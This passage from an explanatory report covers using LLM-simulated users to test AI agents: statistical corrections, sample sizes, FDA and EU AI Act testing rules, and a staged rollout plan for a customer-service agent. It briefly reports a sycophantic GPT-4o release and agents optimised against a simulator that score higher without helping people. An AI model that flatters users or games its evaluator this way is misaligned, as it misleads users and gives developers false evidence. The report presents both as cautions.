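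Social scientists have found savings of about this size. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating human responses as the gold standard and model predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. Hullman and colleagues report that the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes a similar test on two large surveys, which used 100 human responses and achieved a gain of up to 14%. By the formula above, both results correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.35.

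A gain this small may not be worth the trouble. SimulatorArena's 459 writing conversations cost $6.50 each with people and $0.10 each with simulated users. At its single-conversation correlation of 0.33, another 1,000 simulated conversations would add about as much precision as 37 more conversations with people. Those 37 would cost $240, while the simulated conversations, including those for the matched tasks, would cost $146. The developer would save less than $100 on a study costing almost $3,000.

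Better predictions would make the method more attractive, but most of the money would still go to people. The software guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives the example of a $5,000 experiment in which a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The data are invented, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The best plan spends $4,850 on 970 people and $150 on predictions, and is about as precise as a study with 1,900 people and no predictions. Spending more on predictions would help very little, because the remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the human sample.

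### What the correction requires

The developer should randomly choose which tasks people attempt. Suppose that simulated users overstate success by 5 points on easy tasks and 25 points on hard ones, and that half of all tasks are hard, so the average bias is 15 points. If people attempt only the easy tasks, perhaps because the hard ones take too long, the developer subtracts 5 points from the simulated success rate of 78% and reports 73% instead of 63%. Choosing more hard tasks is fine as long as the developer knows each task's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Removing confused participants afterwards is more dangerous, since the tasks that confuse people are probably the ones where simulated users are most wrong.

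The participants also need to resemble the people who will use the released system, because any bias in the human sample, such as from recruiting experienced online workers, carries over into the corrected estimate. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that adjust for this by giving more weight to underrepresented people, but these work only if the researchers have measured the relevant characteristics.

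Different groups of users need separate corrections. In the τ-bench study by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated success rate was about right for speakers of Standard American English but 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single correction based on the human average would lower both groups' estimates by about 5 points, leaving the first more than 5 points too low and the second almost 6 points too high. Two versions of a system also need separate corrections, because the simulated user's bias may differ between them. Separate corrections require more participants. If 300 participants give a margin of error of 5 points for everyone together, splitting them into two equal groups gives a margin of about 7 points for each.

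The developer must also produce the simulated results in the same way for all the tasks. SimulatorArena's profiles would not meet this requirement, since the researchers took them from the same conversations they were trying to predict. The simulator would look more accurate on the matched tasks than on the other 10,000, so the measured difference between human and simulated results would be too small to correct the rest. Fine-tuning the simulator on the matched conversations would cause the same problem. The developer should use one set of human conversations to build the simulator and another to correct its results.

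To correct simulated results, people have to use the system themselves. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a design in which a model rates every conversation and experts rate a random sample of them, and shows how to choose both sample sizes. This is a good way to correct the model's ratings. But if experts rate 300 simulated conversations, the result still estimates how well the system serves simulated users, because no real customers took part in those conversations.

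### Very small samples

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that their weighted method always improves on human data alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true only for large samples, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from the matched tasks, and the estimate may be bad if there are few of them. For results that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between simulated and human results is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of people. The threshold is 0.24 with 20 people and 0.06 with 300.

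The margin of error can also be too narrow if the developer uses the same people to choose the weight and to calculate the result. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 real measurements, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the real measurements alone. Mani and colleagues solve this by splitting the sample in half, choosing the weight on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. Splitting raises the required correlation to about 0.35 with 20 people and 0.08 with 300. So a developer with a few hundred participants has little to worry about, but one with 20 should probably report the human result alone.

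Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a model judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers testing their strongest model are likely to face this limit, since they may not have a better model to judge it. The result is about judging answers, so it doesn't directly apply to simulated users.

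### The case for validation alone

Requiring new human data for every simulated test would remove much of the reason for simulating. A developer who wants to choose five promising prompts out of fifty doesn't need an unbiased success rate for each. If people will test the five anyway, a simulation error wastes some time and may eliminate a good prompt, but it doesn't lead to a false claim about the released system. Hullman and colleagues accept this exploratory use, though they doubt that it always saves effort. They cite Cui and colleagues, who used language models to repeat 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A developer could therefore run many human tests on improvements that exist only in simulation.

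The other defence concerns repeated tests of similar systems. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes calibrating a model with human data, then using it alone for large numbers of estimates if it passes an equivalence test. In such a test, researchers decide in advance how large an error they can accept, then check whether the data rule out a larger error. The paper doesn't extend this to simulating individual behaviour, and it requires independent human validation for safety-critical claims.

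An equivalence test needs a lot of people. If a simulated user has no bias, the success rate is 64% and the correlation is 0.5, then by a rough calculation the developer would need about 800 matched tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the error is under 5 points. With the weighted correction, estimating one system's success rate to within 5 points would take only about 270 people. Validation therefore reduces the number of people needed only if the developer can rely on it for more than three tests.

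Whether the match will last that long is the main point of disagreement. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a blog post on the same debate, argues that reproducing human behaviour on some tasks isn't sufficient evidence that a model will do so on related ones. A new version of a system can break the match even when the tasks stay the same. Suppose that the developer in the earlier example improves how the agent handles vague requests:

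| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 78% | 65% |
| New version | 79% | 75% |

The simulated users were rarely vague, so they hardly benefit from the new version. If the developer subtracts the old difference of 13 points, the new version appears to succeed 66% of the time, and an improvement of 10 points looks like an improvement of one. Subtracting an outdated difference could just as easily hide a decline.

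Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when a simulator is trained on labels that depend on the old system's behaviour, changing the system can make the results extremely variable as well as biased. Counterfactual validation, the test used with simulated shoppers, gives some evidence of whether a simulator stays accurate after a change, but only for changes like those in the test. Relying on an earlier match for a while seems reasonable in a settled domain where new versions differ only slightly, but it is much harder to justify when the new version asks different questions or serves different customers.

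Developers who look for disagreement among several simulated users, instead of recruiting people, may not notice when simulated results fail to match human results, because the models may share the same error. If every simulated customer gives the order number without being asked, the tests will all miss an agent that fails to ask for it. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines a rule for estimates about whole populations that sends estimates to people when the models disagree strongly. Because models can agree on a wrong estimate, the paper concludes that researchers must check the rule itself against human evidence.

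## Which tests to simulate and which to run with people

Most developers can run simulated users every day but can recruit people only occasionally. They have to decide which stages of development, and which claims about the finished system, require tests with people.

### What researchers recommend

Dou and colleagues are the most optimistic about simulation, calling simulated users with profiles a "practical, scalable alternative to human evaluation". Zhou and colleagues would keep human tests but make them smaller. They advise developers to compare agents broadly in simulation, then have people complete a set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones. Developers would then report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same.

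Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators and checking the results against results from demographically diverse people "if possible". Bean and colleagues recommend human testing before any public deployment in healthcare, and address this advice to developers, policymakers and regulators.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Dou and colleagues compared tutors and writing assistants, where a wrong choice gives users a slightly worse product. Bean and colleagues studied whether people with serious symptoms would seek the right care. Still, calling simulated users an "alternative to human evaluation" is too broad even for tutoring and writing, because they can weed out poor assistants but couldn't reliably separate those with similar scores.

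Zhou and colleagues' advice is the most practical, but they don't say how many people the smaller set needs. Suppose one agent succeeds with 64% of people and another with 69%. If each agent has 100 conversations with people, the weaker one would do at least as well as the stronger one about a quarter of the time. A developer could then reject a correct simulated ranking because of chance.

### Formative and final tests of medical devices

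Makers of medical devices have divided their testing by stage for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, describes the practice in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). During design, manufacturers run formative evaluations, which are fairly informal tests of mock-ups or prototypes, to find out what needs changing. They then run a validation test of the final design, in which participants attempt every critical task, meaning one where a mistake could cause serious harm.

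The FDA accepts compromises in formative tests that it doesn't accept in validation. In a formative test, participants can be the company's own employees and can explain their thinking aloud. In validation, participants must represent the intended users and can almost never be employees. They also don't think aloud, since people don't do that in ordinary use.

The FDA also warns that a formative test can miss problems if the participants are "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful". Simulated users have much the same faults, so their results are best treated as formative too. A manufacturer that skips formative testing may not save time, because if the validation test reveals design flaws, the FDA regards that test as formative and the manufacturer still has to validate the corrected design.

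For validation, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, such as children and adults, or nurses and patients. That is enough to find common problems. If a problem affects one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will have it. If it affects one in fifty, the chance is only 26%. A sample of 15 is also far too small to measure a success rate.

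Simulated users don't appear to qualify as participants in the validation of medical devices. The FDA defines a user as a "person", and by "simulated-use testing" it means real people using a device in artificial conditions, for example on a manikin. The agency revised its human factors guidance in August 2026, but according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), it still expects validation with representative users from each distinct group.

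The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer could propose simulated users as an alternative, but it would probably struggle to get them accepted. *Substituting Proxy Participants for Actual Intended Users in Human Factors Validation Testing* (Min, 2025) explains that regulators generally discourage even human stand-ins, such as patients with a similar but more common disease. The manufacturer has to show that it tried hard to recruit the intended users and that the stand-ins are comparable. One way to show comparability is to compare the two groups' results in an earlier test. A manufacturer would therefore need to test some real users before it could make this case for simulated ones.

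IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability of medical devices, has the same two stages but calls the final test a summative evaluation. Since 2020, manufacturers have had to explain how the participants in this test represent the intended user profiles, according to Emergo by UL's *2020 Amendments to IEC 62366* (2020). The standard defines a user profile as a summary of a group's mental, physical and demographic traits, along with relevant knowledge and skills (IEC's *Amendment 1*, 2020). A language model seems unlikely to meet that requirement, but a manufacturer could still use one during design to find faults before recruiting anyone.

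### The EU AI Act

Most chatbots aren't medical devices. For other AI systems, the nearest equivalent is the EU AI Act, which has testing rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must test these systems before release, using measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act allows but doesn't require tests in real-world conditions, which it defines as tests outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, so tests with simulated users don't qualify.

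Developers who test a high-risk system in real-world conditions generally need an approved plan and the informed consent of the people involved. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to test, until 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

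An online shop's customer-service agent would not normally count as high-risk, so its developer has to decide how much human testing is enough.

### Which claims need people

| Claim | What simulation can show | What needs people |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crashes or breaks rules | That it can happen | How often it happens with customers |
| The new version is worse than the old one | Whether it fails tasks that the old one completed | Whether it copes worse with behaviour that simulated users lack |
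| One candidate is better than another | Large differences on which several simulators agree | Close comparisons and the final choice |
| The agent succeeds with 70% of customers | Nothing by itself, though it can make a human estimate more precise | The success rate |
| Customers are satisfied | Obvious annoyances, such as repeated questions | Ratings by people who used the agent |
| The agent serves different groups equally well | Whether putting the same request in another dialect changes the result | Each group's success rate |
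| Customers will buy, or will stay | Very little so far | Decisions made with their own money and time |
| Users will learn more, or become lonelier | Whether the agent behaves in ways that might cause this | Testing or questioning users later, preferably in a randomized trial |

Simulation is most convincing when it reveals a fault. If an agent refunds the wrong card in a single simulated conversation, the developer knows that it can make this mistake, even if the simulated customer sounded unnatural. The developer still needs to read the conversation, since the simulated customer may have caused the failure by giving the wrong order number. Ten thousand simulated conversations without a wrong refund are weaker evidence that the agent won't make one, because real customers may do something that no simulated customer did.

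Simulation also suits comparisons between versions of an agent, as long as the developer keeps the same simulator, tasks and settings. Each task needs several runs. An unchanged agent that completes a task 60% of the time has a 24% chance of passing one run and failing the next.

### A plan for a customer-service agent

Suppose that an online shop has four candidate agents and handles 100,000 customer conversations a week. (The shop and its results are invented.) The developer takes 500 tasks from past requests and runs every candidate on them with three simulators from different companies. That makes 6,000 conversations, which would cost about $600 at SimulatorArena's price of $0.10 each. These are the success rates:

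| Candidate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 63% | 51% |
| B | 77% | 82% | 70% |
| C | 75% | 84% | 69% |
| D | 64% | 69% | 60% |

The rates differ between the three simulators, but B and C beat A and D by at least 9 points with each one. With 500 tasks, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer reads some of A's and D's failures to check that the simulated customers didn't cause them, then drops both agents.

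This carries some risk because all three simulators may have the same blind spot, and A or D might be the best agent for customers who make vague requests. A pilot with 30 people per agent would be a cheap safeguard, but its margin of error is about 17 points, so it would reveal only a large mistake.

B and C are too close to separate in simulation, so the developer now needs people. The number of conversations per agent depends on the smallest difference that the developer wants to detect:

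$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two agents' success rates with people. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly find a difference between equally good agents 5% of the time. The 0.84 is for 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of $p_1 - p_2$. The costs below assume $6.50 per conversation, the price of SimulatorArena's writing conversations with people.

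| Success rates | Conversations per agent | Cost for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 64% and 74% | about 330 | about $4,300 |
| 64% and 69% | about 1,390 | about $18,100 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. Using the simulated results to adjust the human ones would reduce the number needed a little. If the two correlate at 0.35 on single conversations, the developer needs about 290 conversations per agent instead of 330, or 1,220 instead of 1,390 for the smaller difference.

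The shop may not need the larger study, because choosing an agent takes less evidence than proving that it is better. Suppose the true success rates are 64% and 69%, and the developer runs 330 conversations with each agent. The test would find a statistically significant difference only about 28% of the time, but the better agent would still score higher about 91% of the time. The study would also measure each agent's success rate to within about 5 percentage points. If neither agent reaches the minimum the shop set beforehand, the shop shouldn't release either.

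The participants should be the shop's own customers if possible. Both agents should get the same tasks, including every type of request and both easy and hard tasks. If the shop is worried about a particular group, such as speakers of one dialect, it can recruit half the participants from that group and divide them equally between the agents. Each half then has 330 conversations across the two agents. That is enough to detect a gap like the 11-point one Seshadri and colleagues found between dialect groups, which takes about 305 conversations per group, but not enough to tell whether the gap is larger for B than for C. All these numbers assume one conversation per participant, and a study in which each person does several tasks would need more conversations.

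Even if B wins, the shop shouldn't give it to all its customers at once, because B's 330 conversations in the study are too few to find rare errors. An error that B makes once in 1,000 conversations has only a 28% chance of appearing in them. If the shop gives B to a random 3% of customers for a week, it gets about 3,000 conversations, and the chance rises to 95%.

With real customers, there is no known correct result to check the database against, so staff should also review every refund and a random sample of the other conversations to catch errors. The shop can require staff approval for large refunds, and customers should be able to reach a person. The shop can also compare how often customers in each group have to contact it again about the same problem.

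If all goes well, the shop can extend B to 10% of customers, then half, then everyone. It should decide in advance what would stop the release, such as a single payment to the wrong person. Otherwise it may continue because of good customer ratings, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### When to run another human study

Developers change their agents too often to repeat the whole test plan after each change. The FDA has had to decide which changes to a medical device call for new human evidence, and its approach is a useful model. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) describes the decision steps the agency published in May 2026.

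The manufacturer first asks whether the change affects the device's interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling. If it does, the manufacturer asks whether the change creates a new critical task or affects an existing one. If so, the manufacturer considers how complex the interface is, how it has performed and whether existing safeguards are adequate. These answers determine whether the manufacturer should submit new validation results to the FDA.

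For an AI system tested with simulated users, four changes should lead to a new human study.

**A new user group** requires a new study, which only needs to include that group. An error measured with one group may not apply to another, as Seshadri and colleagues' comparison of dialects showed.

An agent that has only handled returns may start to handle a new kind of task, such as disputed charges, where customers are angrier and less likely to have the right documents. Earlier tests with people don't show how well simulated customers imitate people in these disputes.

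A new prompt, or an update that the model's provider makes without being asked, can change how closely a simulator matches people. Zhou and colleagues tried to make their prompt more realistic, for example, but the new prompt increased the calibration error. The developer may not have to recruit anyone to check a changed simulator. If they kept the agent that people used in the last study, they can run the new simulator with that agent on the same tasks and compare the results with the existing human ones.

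**A system trained against the simulator that tests it** can learn to score higher with the simulator without getting any better for people. This happened with the writing assistant that gained 20 points in simulation without people noticing any improvement. Rewriting an agent's prompt until its simulated score rises has a similar but weaker effect. Testing with a different simulator is at best a partial remedy, because many simulators behave alike. Seshadri and colleagues warn that systems optimised in this way may look robust in benchmarks but fail people who communicate in ways the simulators rarely reproduce.

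Other changes, such as a corrected typo in a refund message, need only the usual simulated comparison with the old version. When a human study is necessary, it can often be limited to what has changed, as the FDA allows for modified devices. If the manufacturer made the change to fix a known problem, the agency also suggests showing participants both versions and asking whether the new one could cause any other difficulty. Chatbot developers could ask the same question.

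### Risks to participants and to customers

Some tests would be wrong to run with people first, such as recruiting suicidal people to find out whether an untested chatbot gives them dangerous advice. A developer who tests the chatbot with simulated users can catch such advice without endangering anyone. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework* describes a way to estimate the risks of medical chatbots using synthetic conversations between a chatbot and a potentially suicidal user.

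A chatbot that passes the simulated test may still be unsafe, because real people may hint at their crisis, joke about it or deny it. The next test should expose people to as little risk as possible. Bean and colleagues gave healthy participants written scenarios for this reason, and they recommend more realistic tests only once chatbots succeed with scenarios. The FDA expects manufacturers to test a device in artificial conditions before testing it in actual use. When Google tested AMIE with real patients, a doctor watched every conversation.

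Most human studies of customer service are much less risky. Seshadri and colleagues classified their study as minimal risk, since participants only pretended to return or exchange things. They told people in advance what the study involved, paid the same rate in every country and let anyone withdraw without penalty. The main burden on participants was the 35 to 40 minutes the study took. A developer can avoid wasting participants' time by first fixing the faults that simulation reveals, and by recruiting enough people to answer the question.

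If a team skips the human study, the risk of an untested system falls on its first customers, who haven't agreed to take part in a test, aren't paid and may not know that anything has changed. A customer whose refund goes to the wrong card loses real money, and there may be no researcher watching who can correct the error.

The number of people affected is also much larger. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers belong to a group for whom the agent's success rate is 11 points lower than for everyone else, and the simulated users didn't show this gap. With 100,000 conversations a week, the gap causes about 1,100 extra failures a week in that group. A study with 660 paid volunteers could have found it before release.
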